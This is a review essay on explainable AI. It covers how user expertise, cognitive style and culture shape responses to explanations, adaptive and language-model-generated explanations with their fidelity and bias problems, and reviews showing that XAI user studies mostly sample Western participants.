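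A 2022 paper by the same pair supports part of this result. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports its finding that, for people with some knowledge of the subject, feature attribution met more of these aims than other explanations did, however complex the model was. A plausible reason is that a list of scores helps only readers who can tell whether the scores make sense. Someone who knows nothing about forests cannot judge whether soil type deserves a large score. Still, crime and forestry differ in more than familiarity, so comparing the two tasks is weaker evidence than giving one task to experts and novices.

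Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert directly compared users with different expertise in *Visual, textual or hybrid* (2021). Lay users preferred visual explanations to textual ones but understood them less well. Combining the two improved their understanding over visuals alone. Designers who choose a format by asking users what they like may therefore choose one that users understand less well. The robot rankings are also a limited guide for designers, because they recorded preferences and impressions.

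### Thinking style and education

People with the same knowledge may still differ in how much effort they want to put into understanding an explanation. Psychologists call the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking "need for cognition". Cau and Spano tested whether this trait matters in loan decisions, with 288 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. All had high English proficiency, but the paper does not give their countries. Most had little experience approving loans, and the average self-rating was 1.83 out of 5.

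Each participant practised on eight loan applications and then decided eight more, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The remaining four groups also saw an explanation, which was either similar cases, SHAP scores, a rule or counterfactuals. The AI had been right 83% of the time in testing, but Cau and Spano chose cases so that it was right on only five of the final eight, to see whether people would follow bad advice.

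Cau and Spano measured need for cognition with a six-question scale and split participants at the median into a high and a low group. Among people who saw explanations, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = 0.47). Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important, the explanation second and the information about the AI last, although the researchers had expected the low group to pay more attention to the AI's prediction than to the explanation.

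Earlier experiments had more mixed results. Cau and Spano describe a nutrition task on which people with a high need for cognition generally performed better. In a study of music recommendations, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident and those with a high need less confident, but a follow-up found no such effect. People had to open the explanations themselves in the first music study, whereas the explanations were always visible in the follow-up. The follow-up paper suggests that this might explain the different results. The loan study also showed its explanations automatically, so its result is consistent with that explanation.

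The loan result does not rule out a small effect. The researchers planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, and dividing participants at the median can put people with nearly identical scores into opposite groups.

The AI's displayed confidence influenced participants much more clearly than their thinking style did. High confidence multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 3.4, although two of the four high-confidence predictions in the final session were wrong. SHAP scores did not significantly improve accuracy. Follow-up analyses suggested that counterfactuals did, even though participants found them harder to understand than SHAP scores.

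Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, looked at a wider range of personal differences. They analysed survey responses collected in early 2022 from 698 people in the United States. Each participant read one of six scenarios, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six written explanations of the decision. One, the "complete" explanation, listed every cause. The others were a counterfactual, a comparison with the person's own past, a comparison with someone who got the opposite result, and two comparisons with people who got the same result.

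The complete explanation came first overall on every measure, including understandability, usefulness and trust. This conflicts with a common recommendation in XAI to give people a few selected causes and a contrast. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete version, but felt that this version helped them understand the decision better. For the loan refusal, however, participants most liked the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant.

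People with more education found the complete explanation more understandable. Decision-making style had only weak, indirect effects. People who described themselves as rational decision-makers reported slightly more motivation to look into the decision, with a difference of one standard deviation in style corresponding to a difference of 0.07 standard deviations in motivation. Tailoring explanations to decision-making style would therefore probably achieve little.

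The written comments may matter more. In 135 of them, participants judged an explanation by whether it mentioned factors they already considered important or irrelevant. "Income matters," one wrote about the loan. Such comments were least common in the medical scenarios, where participants had less knowledge. An explanation can therefore satisfy people because it agrees with what they already believe, whether or not it describes the model well. Ahn and colleagues measured only perceptions, which they acknowledge may differ from understanding.

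### Wrong advice and unmeasured expertise

The more serious risk is overreliance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved teams of people and AI, but only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team, so a person could improve by agreeing with the AI more often. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, the team can do better than either alone only if the person knows when to disagree.

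People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase that benefit, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Results from later studies differ on how general this problem is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's advice over one's own judgement, and four without it. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used domain experts on tasks that matched their work. Other studies did find the bias among experts doing realistic work, but it was much weaker.

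This pattern suggests that results from crowd workers overstate how readily a doctor would accept bad advice at work, but it does not show that the doctor's knowledge is the reason. Crowd workers know less about the subject, but they also earn more by finishing quickly and face no consequences if a fictional defendant reoffends. To separate knowledge from motivation, researchers would need to give experts a task they have no reason to care about, or give novices a strong reason to be careful. The survey mentions two studies of the first kind, in which people such as medical students did work unlike their own. Both found automation bias, which makes motivation a serious rival explanation.

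Differences in expertise can also make valid studies appear to contradict each other. The survey describes a disagreement over whether a chatbot that analyses data should say which statistical methods it used. Studies of domain experts and data analysts concluded that it should, because these users wanted to check the results. Studies of lay people found that they wanted evidence for a recommendation but did not ask how the system had reached it. Both conclusions can be right, but a designer cannot choose between them if they are reported only as what "users" want.

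Only 12 of the 41 studies listed in the survey tested the domain experts their systems were meant for. Most studies report some information about their participants' expertise, but too little for a proper comparison, and most rely on self-ratings, which depend on whom people compare themselves with. A nurse who handles all the software on her ward might rate her computer knowledge at 4 out of 5, while a programmer surrounded by specialists might rate his at 3. Researchers who divide participants at the midpoint would then classify the nurse, but not the programmer, as an expert.

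The robot experiment avoided much of this problem by combining self-ratings with a knowledge test, but it compared only two extremes, so its results reveal little about the many people in between. The survey recommends reporting knowledge of AI, data analysis and the subject separately, and backing up self-ratings with facts such as education, job and years of experience. It also recommends repeating existing studies with different groups of users to show whether their results depend on who took part.

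## Systems that adapt the explanation to the user

Some systems are designed to fit the explanation to each user. To do this fully, a system has to estimate what the user knows, choose the content and format, generate the explanation, check it against the model, and learn from the user's response.

### How tailoring works, step by step

The simplest way to estimate what a user knows is to ask. *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (2025) proposes educational software that starts with a survey and refines the answers by observing behaviour, such as whether a learner skips the diagrams. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates expertise from the wording of a question and the way the person types it. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a memory of past conversations to estimate which facts would be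 new to someone. If a loan applicant asked yesterday how the bank measures debt, today's explanation of the loan decision could leave that out.

The system then chooses the explanation's content and format. *PREF-XAI* (2026) has the user rank a few candidate explanations, then uses the ranking to estimate how much that user would value others. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) orders the sentences based on how the user organised information when interpreting earlier explanations. It treats interpretation as separate from preference, because knowing which explanations people like does not show how they make sense of them.

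Designers increasingly use a language model to generate the explanation. They give it the feature attributions, the applicant's details and a description of the audience. The text then needs checking. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a checking component compares each feature's rank, sign and value in the draft with the original SHAP table. If a draft wrongly told the applicant that debt had helped, the component would report a wrong sign and the system would send back a correction.

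A draft can also be accurate but incomplete. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinicians, measures the share of total SHAP attribution that a narrative covers and reports 0.942 out of 1. In the loan example, a text that mentioned only income would cover 58% of the attribution but omit the one factor that counted against the applicant.

Finally, the system updates its choices using feedback such as ratings or mistakes, which can conflict.

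### Whether users understand the inputs

An explanation that names a factor is useful only if the reader knows what the factor means. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a loan refusal based on low "income" and "character". Most people understand "income", but "character" is ambiguous. Their questionnaire measures how well a group of users think they understand each input, so designers can identify unclear inputs before training a model.

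People rate statements such as "I know what this feature measures" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). There are eight statements for a numerical input and nine for a categorical one. The researchers developed the statements through expert interviews, focus groups and a pilot study, then recruited 1,440 people from six English-speaking countries. Each person rated three of nine inputs from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol, credit score and recruitment strategy. The researchers used half the sample to find the scale's structure and the other half to confirm it.

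The answers formed two groups, one about what the input means and how it is measured, and one about whether it makes sense for the prediction. The second group partly measures agreement, because its three statements are that the input should be used, is important and is fair. An applicant who understands why a lender uses postcodes but objects to it would get a low score. When a focus-group participant suggested rating fairness, the researchers set the idea aside as unrelated to understanding, yet the final scale includes a statement about fairness.

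The scale also measures only perceived understanding. More than 70% of the ratings for each input came from the United Kingdom, and Rossberg and colleagues caution against generalising the results beyond English-speaking, Western users of the recruitment platform.

Designers could use the scores to favour familiar inputs during training, which might make the model less accurate. They could instead leave the model unchanged and remove the obscure inputs from its explanations, which preserves accuracy but makes the explanations less faithful. If "character" had decided the case, the applicant would get an explanation that was easy to understand but left out the actual reason.

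### Balancing preference and performance

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when preference and performance conflict. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, a digital assistant suggested a turn and explained why, and the participant decided whether to follow it. About 30% of the suggestions were the opposite of the best turn, and their explanations contained a giveaway that participants had learned to look for, such as a mention of the weather.

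Each explanation was a sentence, a map highlighting the relevant parts of the scene, or a decision tree with one path highlighted. The researchers made all the explanations by hand so that they could compare formats without the flaws of any particular explanation method.

The first experiment had 30 participants, with an average age of about 24. They preferred sentences to maps, and maps to trees. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with maps. Trees took the longest to read, but participants made fewer consecutive mistakes with them than with either other format, perhaps because a tree makes it easier to see what went wrong. The researchers found no significant tendency for participants to perform best with their favourite format.

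The researchers then designed an algorithm that tracks two things for each format: whether the person wants to see it again, and whether the person takes the right turn when using it. It converts each record into a score:

$$v_i=-\frac{1}{k}\,n_i^-\,\frac{n_i}{n_i^+}$$

Here *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the person has used format *i*, *n<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *n<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the numbers of good and bad outcomes, and *k* is the number of formats with at least one bad outcome. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so a format with more bad outcomes appears less often. The ratings produce a preference distribution, *d<sub>P</sub>*, and the turns produce a performance distribution, *d<sub>T</sub>*. The algorithm mixes them:

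$$d_B=\lambda\,d_P+(1-\lambda)\,d_T$$

The weight λ depends on whether the person seems about to make a mistake. A neural network predicts the person's next turn from the car's position, the goal, the nearest roadblock and what it has learned about them. If the network gives the correct turn a 90% probability, λ is 0.9 and preference dominates. If it gives a wrong turn a 90% probability, λ is 0.1 and performance dominates.

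The table applies these formulas to an invented participant who dislikes trees but navigates well with them, after using each format ten times.

| Format | Negative ratings | Wrong turns | Chance of appearing when a correct turn is likely | Chance of appearing when a mistake is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | 3 | 53% | 26% |
| Map | 2 | 4 | 33% | 13% |
| Decision tree | 4 | 1 | 15% | 61% |

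In the follow-up experiment, 60 people each used the balanced system and one alternative. The alternative chose formats at random, by preference alone or by performance alone, or always showed sentences. People accepted less wrong advice with the balanced system than with random formats (p = 0.03) and felt it suited their preferences better (p = 0.04). They also accepted less wrong advice (p = 0.02) and took fewer unnecessary steps (p = 0.04) with the balanced system than with the preference-only system, even though they rated the preference-only system's explanations higher while using it (p = 0.02).

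The balanced system did not differ significantly from the performance-only system or from always showing sentences. Silva and colleagues infer that designers could use balancing in a new setting without first running a study to find the best format. The evidence for this is weak. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each comparison had only 15 people, too few to rule out a meaningful difference. The network that predicted people's turns was also trained partly on data from the first experiment, so this system did depend on an earlier study.

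The comparison with the preference-only system is more informative because it shows that following people's ratings can leave them more likely to accept bad advice. Correcting for this was relatively easy in the simulation, where the assistant always had access to the correct turn. A bank, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The participants were also mostly university students, and the system changed only the format of the explanation.

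### Expert and lay versions from one prompt

Language models can change the content and wording as well. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) used them to produce an expert and a lay explanation in a single response. Their data came from the fitness trackers of 71 people in Sweden, Italy, Greece and Cyprus. An algorithm sorted hourly records into two clusters, which the researchers labelled positive and negative well-being. They then trained a classifier to reproduce the clusters, so that LIME could explain why a record belonged to one of them.

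The prompt describes the data and the task, and gives one or more worked examples, each with a record, its cluster and LIME's feature scores. It then gives a new record and its cluster, but no scores. The language model has to produce the scores itself, as a structured list for experts, and turn them into a paragraph for everyone else.

The researchers tested fidelity by correlating the language models' feature rankings with LIME's for 20 records. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

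| Language model | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The examples clearly help, but even the best result is only indirect evidence of fidelity. The language model infers LIME's probable output for a record from its output for other records, without testing the classifier. If the rankings vary little between records, copying an example would also produce a high correlation. A person whose result had an unusual cause could then receive an explanation that fits most other people's results but not their own.

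The published sample has other problems. The lay paragraph attributes one person's negative well-being to "low exertion points (25.299) and step count (502.444)", which is more precise than a lay reader needs. It also mentions a general lack of activity but omits sedentary minutes, which the paper's discussion of the LIME chart for the same record lists as a factor that lowered well-being.

The researchers also tested the explanations on 56 people, 39 of them from science and engineering fields. First, 25 people rated the LIME chart and the other 31 rated the paragraph, on a scale from −3 to 3. The paragraph scored 0.46 for practical quality, which includes clarity and ease of use, and the chart scored 0.17, but the difference was not significant. When everyone then saw both, the paragraph scored 1.00 and the chart −0.16, a significant difference. The first comparison is closer to normal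 use, because people outside a study would usually see only one explanation. Neither comparison tested whether participants understood the explanation correctly.

### Feedback for students

*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer sequence of prompts to write feedback for students taking online courses. A model predicts whether a student will pass, based on 45 measures of behaviour during the first five weeks. An explanation method, such as LIME, identifies the measures that influenced the prediction. A language model then selects which causes to mention, following one of several theories from social science. One theory favours causes that are unusual, recent and within the student's control. A final prompt has the model turn the selected causes into short feedback on the student's goal, progress and next steps.

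Another of the theories recommends leaving out what the student already knows. The prompt contained the student's behaviour and the course content but nothing about what the student knew, so the language model had to guess. For example, one sample of feedback includes the phrase "Assuming you know your general engagement levels".

The researchers recruited 114 students through Prolific and asked them to imagine that the explanations described their own performance in three courses. The students preferred the new explanations to standard ones 89.52% of the time. However, each choice included three new explanations and one standard one, so choosing at random would have picked a new one 75% of the time. GPT-4o had also drawn new charts for the text, so the wording alone may not explain the preference.

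Participants then chose what to do next, such as attempting more problems. The researchers changed the corresponding measures in simulated student records and ran another prediction model. Average predicted performance rose by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method, but no student actually studied differently. Students who attempt more problems may pass more often because they are more motivated, in which case the advice would help less than the simulation suggests.

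The feedback can also differ depending on which explanation method is used. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) compared five methods on the same students and models and found that the methods systematically disagreed.

### Whether clearer text improves decisions

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. People with the least previous exposure to XAI gained the most. This supports giving novices extra explanation, but the experiment measured only perceptions.

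*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good explanatory text improves decisions. The study used forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, with language models standing in for non-expert readers. In one task, the language models estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a written explanation. The difference was not significant. The text did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. When the inputs were unlike the training data, the text made the language models less likely to flag an unreliable forecast.

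A control experiment indicated that text raised confidence regardless of its content. This pattern would lead to overreliance, but text may not affect language models the way it affects people.

Tailored explanations may also differ less than intended. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), evaluators tried to identify whether an explanation was meant for an AI expert, a domain expert or a non-expert. In a construction scenario, they correctly identified 55.0% of the explanations for domain experts, 44.0% of those for AI experts and 36.7% of those for non-experts, the last little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The explanations for non-experts apparently were not distinctive, and according to the paper, some content remained highly technical. Readers' language and literacy may matter as much as their expertise, but the experiments by Silva and colleagues, Paraschou and colleagues, and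 Swamy and colleagues varied neither.

### Plausible falsehoods and stereotypes

A language model may also change the reason for a decision while simplifying it. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, 2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each prompt included the three most important features and their SHAP values, and the researchers checked whether the explanation correctly stated the direction of each feature's effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 71.2%.

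In 86% of these errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, in the promotion data, one to five years of work experience counted in favour of every employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini usually described it as a disadvantage. More women than men were in this experience range, so the text correctly stated whether the most important feature helped or hurt the person for 37% of women and 70% of men.

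That gap came from the employees' data, but personal labels caused other differences. Each prompt stated that the predictive model had not used characteristics such as sex, race or health. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health for 27.9% of students with poorer health, compared with 1.8% of the others, and in nearly half of these mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome. GPT-4.1 wrote more positively to girls than to boys, and when the researchers relabelled girls as boys, its tone became only as positive as it was for actual boys.

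Well-meant additions to an explanation can leave less room for other information. For 38% of non-white law applicants and 12% of white ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that the decision had not involved characteristics such as race. These statements took up part of the 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt disclosed race, and 28.0% when it did not.

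These results are a warning about any system that personalises text using a profile of the reader. Estimates of expertise could cause similar problems. For example, a specialist writing in a second language on a small phone may type slowly and use simple words, and a system that treats these as signs of low expertise would give them the beginner's version.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found that removing personal details eliminated most differences in tone and coverage but not the false statements, and led GPT-4o mini to invent more feature values for women and younger employees. The two most faithful language models showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups, but did show differences in coverage or tone. Designers therefore need a faithful language model and tests that compare explanations with and without personal details.

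### Layered detail and user control

Another option is to give everyone the same short explanation and let them open further layers of detail. This avoids guessing who is an expert. It could also suit the novices and experts studied by Abarca and colleagues, who conclude that no-code tools must balance accessibility for beginners with diagnostic depth for experts. However, many readers may never open the second layer, so the first has to include the factor that decided the case.

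User control can correct a system's mistakes about the user. Someone wrongly classified as a beginner could switch to the technical version or tell the system to stop using their typing speed. But control also lets people choose the explanations they like, and in the driving experiment, a system that followed preferences led people to accept more wrong advice than the balanced one did.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the essential content and let people choose the rest. Every version of the loan explanation would state that debt counted against the applicant, and the system would check for that statement before sending the explanation. The applicant could choose between a sentence and a chart, and how much detail to see.

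## Reviews that count who takes part in the studies

Many of the experiments described so far tested people in the United States or other English-speaking countries, and a few did not state where their participants lived. These examples are too few to show whether the same is true of the whole field, so several research teams have systematically collected studies and counted who took part in them.

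### Where 206 user studies found their participants

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) provides the most direct count for XAI. In July 2022, Peters and Carman searched three research databases for English-language papers, published since January 2012, in which researchers asked more than five people about explanations of AI outputs. Most of the 2,523 results were duplicates, technical papers or theory. After removing these and adding 14 papers found through citations, they had 206 user studies, 195 of them from 2019 or later.

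Of the 206 papers, 99 gave no country or region for their participants. Of the other 107, 87 sampled only WEIRD populations, 11 had mixed samples and 9 sampled only non-WEIRD populations. The table lists some of the places. A paper that recruited in several countries counts once for each.

| Country or region named | Papers |
|---|---|
| United States | 53 |
| United Kingdom | 13 |
| Germany | 12 |
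| Canada | 9 |
| China | 5 |
| South or Latin America, no country given | 5 |
| India | 4 |
| Brazil | 2 |
| Japan | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 |
| Costa Rica | 1 |
| Africa, no country given | 1 |

China, India, Brazil and Costa Rica are the only Global South countries the papers named. Together they have 12 mentions, one fewer than the United Kingdom. No paper named an African country. Twenty papers had any non-WEIRD participants, but Japan and South Korea count as non-WEIRD, so at most 20 included people from the Global South.

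Peters and Carman also looked for any sign, such as a sentence among a paper's limitations, that the researchers had considered whether people from other cultures might respond differently to the explanations. They found none in 193 of the 206 papers. They think this matters because psychologists have found cultural differences in how people explain behaviour.

Most literature reviews had also missed the problem. In September 2022 Peters and Carman collected 34 reviews of XAI user studies. Of these, 28 did not mention that culture might affect what people need from an explanation, and 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling.

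### How much the missing countries could change the result

The 87 WEIRD-only papers are 81% of those that gave a location, but nearly half the papers gave none. If every one of those 99 papers had in fact included non-WEIRD participants, the WEIRD-only share of the whole collection would be at its lowest. If all 99 had sampled only WEIRD people, it would be at its highest:

$$\frac{87}{206}\approx 42\%\qquad\qquad\frac{87+99}{206}\approx 90\%$$

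The 81% figure holds for the whole collection only if the papers that don't report their participants' backgrounds resemble those that do. The share of all papers with at least some non-WEIRD participants lies between 10% and 58%, depending on how many of the non-reporting papers included them.

These ranges are wide, but the true share of WEIRD-only papers in XAI is probably well above the lower limit of 42%. WEIRD-only papers would be a majority of the 206 if just 17 of the 99 that don't report their participants' country belonged with them. Many of those 99 may have used American samples. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) studied papers from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found that authors rarely named the country when readers could assume it was the United States. The exact share for XAI can't be known without asking the original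 researchers.

Asking researchers where their participants came from may not settle the question. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, a similar count for another conference, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) emailed the owners of 42 datasets for missing details. Nineteen replied, but the country remained unknown for nine of those datasets.

### Conclusions wider than the samples

A study can reasonably test only Germans if it draws conclusions only about Germans, so Peters and Carman also checked how far each paper's claims extended. They called a paper "restricted" if it limited its conclusions to the participants or the population they were recruited from, for example by writing "our participants" or using the past tense. They called a paper "unrestricted" if it made at least one claim about users, humans or non-experts in general. For instance, one paper concluded that humans often fail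 to trust an AI when they should, whereas a restricted version would be that the participants often failed to do so.

A single broad sentence was enough for a paper to count as drawing unrestricted conclusions, even if the paper was careful elsewhere. Peters and Carman justify this on the grounds that authors revise a manuscript several times and could have qualified the sentence. They applied the test only to the 107 papers that gave a location, because the others might have had diverse samples. Seventy-five of the 107 drew unrestricted conclusions.

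| Participants | Restricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 24 | 63 | 72% |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 64% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 4 | 5 | 56% |

If researchers matched their claims to their samples, broad claims would be more common in papers with mixed samples. Peters and Carman found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.51), and no significant association between broader claims and a larger number of countries (p = 0.59).

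The comparison of sample types is weak evidence because two of the groups are small. Only 11 papers had mixed samples, so reclassifying one would change the share that drew unrestricted conclusions by nine percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 35% to 85%, and for the nine non-WEIRD papers from about 27% to 81%. The data are consistent with researchers who used mixed samples generalising much less than others, or somewhat more. Grouping the papers by number of countries makes the groups less uneven in size. Of the 82 papers that named one country or region, 68% drew unrestricted conclusions, compared with 76% of the 25 that named several, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

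The better evidence is the 63 papers with only WEIRD participants but conclusions about people in general. Peters and Carman accept that such broad claims can be justified, since researchers may have good reason to think nationality makes no difference to a particular result. They object that the papers don't include those reasons, which is hard to dispute when 193 of the 206 papers don't mention culture.

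However, the test judges papers strictly by their grammar. Many researchers write "users prefer" as shorthand for what their participants preferred, and many readers probably take it that way. Two outside researchers reclassified a quarter of the papers and mostly agreed with the original coding, so people can apply the rule consistently, but this doesn't show that the papers' authors believed their results held worldwide. The 70% is best taken as a measure of how often papers don't state the limits of their results.

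Of the 34 literature reviews, 28 also drew unrestricted conclusions. Only one of the 34 warned against overgeneralising from experiments, and Peters and Carman quote a sentence in which that review itself overgeneralises.

### Sixteen papers about the Global South

Okolo and colleagues instead searched for XAI research that concerned the Global South, whether or not it tested anyone. Between August and October 2021, they ran 192 searches, pairing each of eight phrases for XAI with each of 24 for the region or its people, and found 208 papers. They removed duplicates, general surveys and papers that used the search terms only in their references, which left 115. Closer reading reduced these to 16, all from 2019 or later.

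Six of the 16 papers were about India, and five were about several countries or the Global South in general. There was one each on Africa, Brazil, Colombia, the Philippines and Kazakhstan. Okolo and colleagues attribute the larger number of papers about India to the country's many universities and industrial research laboratories. The search terms may also have contributed, because the only individual countries they included were India, Kenya and South Africa. The search would find a paper about Brazil or China only if the paper also contained a phrase such as "rural" or "developing countries". None of the papers were about China, though Peters and Carman found five user studies with participants there.

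Thirteen of the papers applied a technical XAI method, usually SHAP or LIME, and all 13 used at least some local data. Three involved the intended users, and one of those three put a system into use.

The three papers counted as "engaged" involved people in very different ways. One presents a model of safe-sex practices based on survey data on more than 10,000 sex workers in India, but nobody had tested the model in practice when the paper was published. Another reports interviews with community health workers in rural India about AI tools they might use in future. Only the third describes a system in actual use, which IBM researchers in India built with a fashion house to forecast clothing sales. Its users were clothing designers and the buyers who decide what shops stock. They found that it helped their work and made sales trends easier to understand, but they were professionals in a commercial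 business, so the result is limited evidence about explanations for people with little schooling.

To show how small the literature is, Okolo and colleagues compared their 16 papers with the roughly 18,000 on XAI that Google Scholar listed for the same three years. That would put the Global South's share below 0.1%, but the 16 papers are what remained of 208 search results after screening, while the 18,000 are unscreened results that include duplicates, surveys and papers that mention XAI in passing. Using unscreened results for both gives 208 against 18,000, or about 1.2%. This is still rough, because the 208 came from three search services and the 18,000 from one. A fair comparison would apply the same screening to a random sample of the 18,000. The share would almost certainly still be small, but there is no good estimate of it.

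A similar problem affects the finding that only three of the 16 papers engaged users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* started from 18,254 papers and found 128 that had tested explanations on people, or 0.7%, a far smaller share than three in 16. But the researchers read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation", so they probably missed many studies that described their participants in other words. Peters and Carman found 206 user studies in a far smaller set of search results, although their criteria were somewhat broader.

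The same paper cites an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Three out of 16, or 19%, is about the same rate. Failing to involve users is common throughout XAI, but there is so little Global South research that the usual rate leaves only a few studies with users.

### Whether XAI is worse than neighbouring fields

Linxen and colleagues examined CHI papers from 2016 to 2020. Of the 2,768 papers that had studied people, only 1,076 named the participants' country or allowed the reviewers to infer it. Those papers contained 1,507 samples, 73% of which were Western. Peters and Carman compare this with their own figure of 81% and suggest that the skew toward Western samples may be worse in XAI.

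However, the 73% is a share of samples, whereas Peters and Carman counted papers. A paper that recruits in three countries contributes three samples. Septiandri and colleagues recounted the CHI data by paper, which allows a closer comparison. They also counted papers from FAccT, a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems.

| Literature | Papers with a known country | Only Western or WEIRD | Mixed | Only non-Western or non-WEIRD |
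|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI user studies, 2012–2022 | 107 | 81% | 10% | 8% |
| CHI, 2016–2020 | 1,076 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| FAccT, 2018–2022 | 128 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

The gap between 81% and 76% could be chance (p ≈ 0.2 on a standard test). The last column shows a clearer difference, with studies devoted entirely to people outside the West about twice as common at CHI as in XAI (p ≈ 0.01). The comparison calls for some caution because the reviews classified countries by different schemes and covered different years. The last column still matters for the Global South because researchers who recruit only in India can ask questions that arise there, whereas those running a mixed study usually ask everyone the same questions.

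The FAccT figure looks the most similar to the XAI figure but measures something different, because 90 of the 128 FAccT papers recruited nobody and used only existing datasets. The most popular datasets were American income records (23 papers), records on American defendants (21) and the details of 1,000 German loan applicants (13). Septiandri and colleagues deliberately counted the people in a dataset again each time a paper used it, to show the influence of popular datasets, so the 1,000 Germans became 13,000 participants. The count is therefore more useful for judging whose data fairness researchers analyse than whose opinions they ask for. The datasets that researchers had collected themselves, through interviews or surveys, were slightly less Western, but the difference was not significant.

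The choice of measure can reverse how two conferences rank. FAccT had a larger share of exclusively Western papers than CHI, but how often a country appeared at FAccT, relative to its population, was less closely linked to how rich, educated, industrialised or democratic it was. This second measure depends only on the order of countries. Septiandri and colleagues explain that halving the number of American participants would leave the United States in first place and the score unchanged. A conference's study participants could therefore come overwhelmingly from one country and the conference could still score fairly well.

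To allow for the size of countries, Linxen and colleagues used a simple ratio:

$$\psi=\frac{\text{country's share of all samples}}{\text{country's share of the world's population}}$$

A value of 1 means that a country appears as often as expected for its population. At CHI the United States scored 7.70 and India 0.21, so relative to population, American samples were about 37 times as common as Indian ones. The XAI counts were 53 papers for the United States and four for India. Since India has roughly four times as many people, the equivalent factor is about 55, but with only four Indian papers it could easily have been much higher or lower.

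Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, a review of 158 user studies from 2017 to 2022 on explanations for recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or music. Only 74 studies reported where participants lived. Of these, 24 recruited in the United States and six in China, the next most common country. Of the 7,646 people whose country was known, 3,381 were in the United States, about as many as in the next eight countries combined. Africa, Central and South America, Eastern Europe and South-East Asia hardly appeared. Only one of the 158 studies analysed whether location affected how people responded to the explanations.

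*Cultural Considerations in AI Systems for the Global South* (Anuyah, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 12 papers on designing AI systems to suit the region's cultures. Healthcare and intelligent assistants were prominent subjects, and transparency was among the challenges. Twelve papers is a small number for a subject much broader than XAI, but like the 16 found by Okolo and colleagues, they are the ones left after screening, so the count doesn't show the share of AI research on this subject.

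### Language, platforms and countries

All the XAI counts left out papers that weren't in English. Peters and Carman acknowledge that Chinese-language research in particular might offset some of the bias they found, and Okolo and colleagues suggest that work published in Spanish could explain why they found so little on Central and South America. Including these papers would probably lower the WEIRD share, but it would take another 68 studies with non-WEIRD participants to bring the WEIRD-only share of papers with a known location below half. English-language papers also have the widest influence, so a gap in them matters even if research in other languages has partly filled it.

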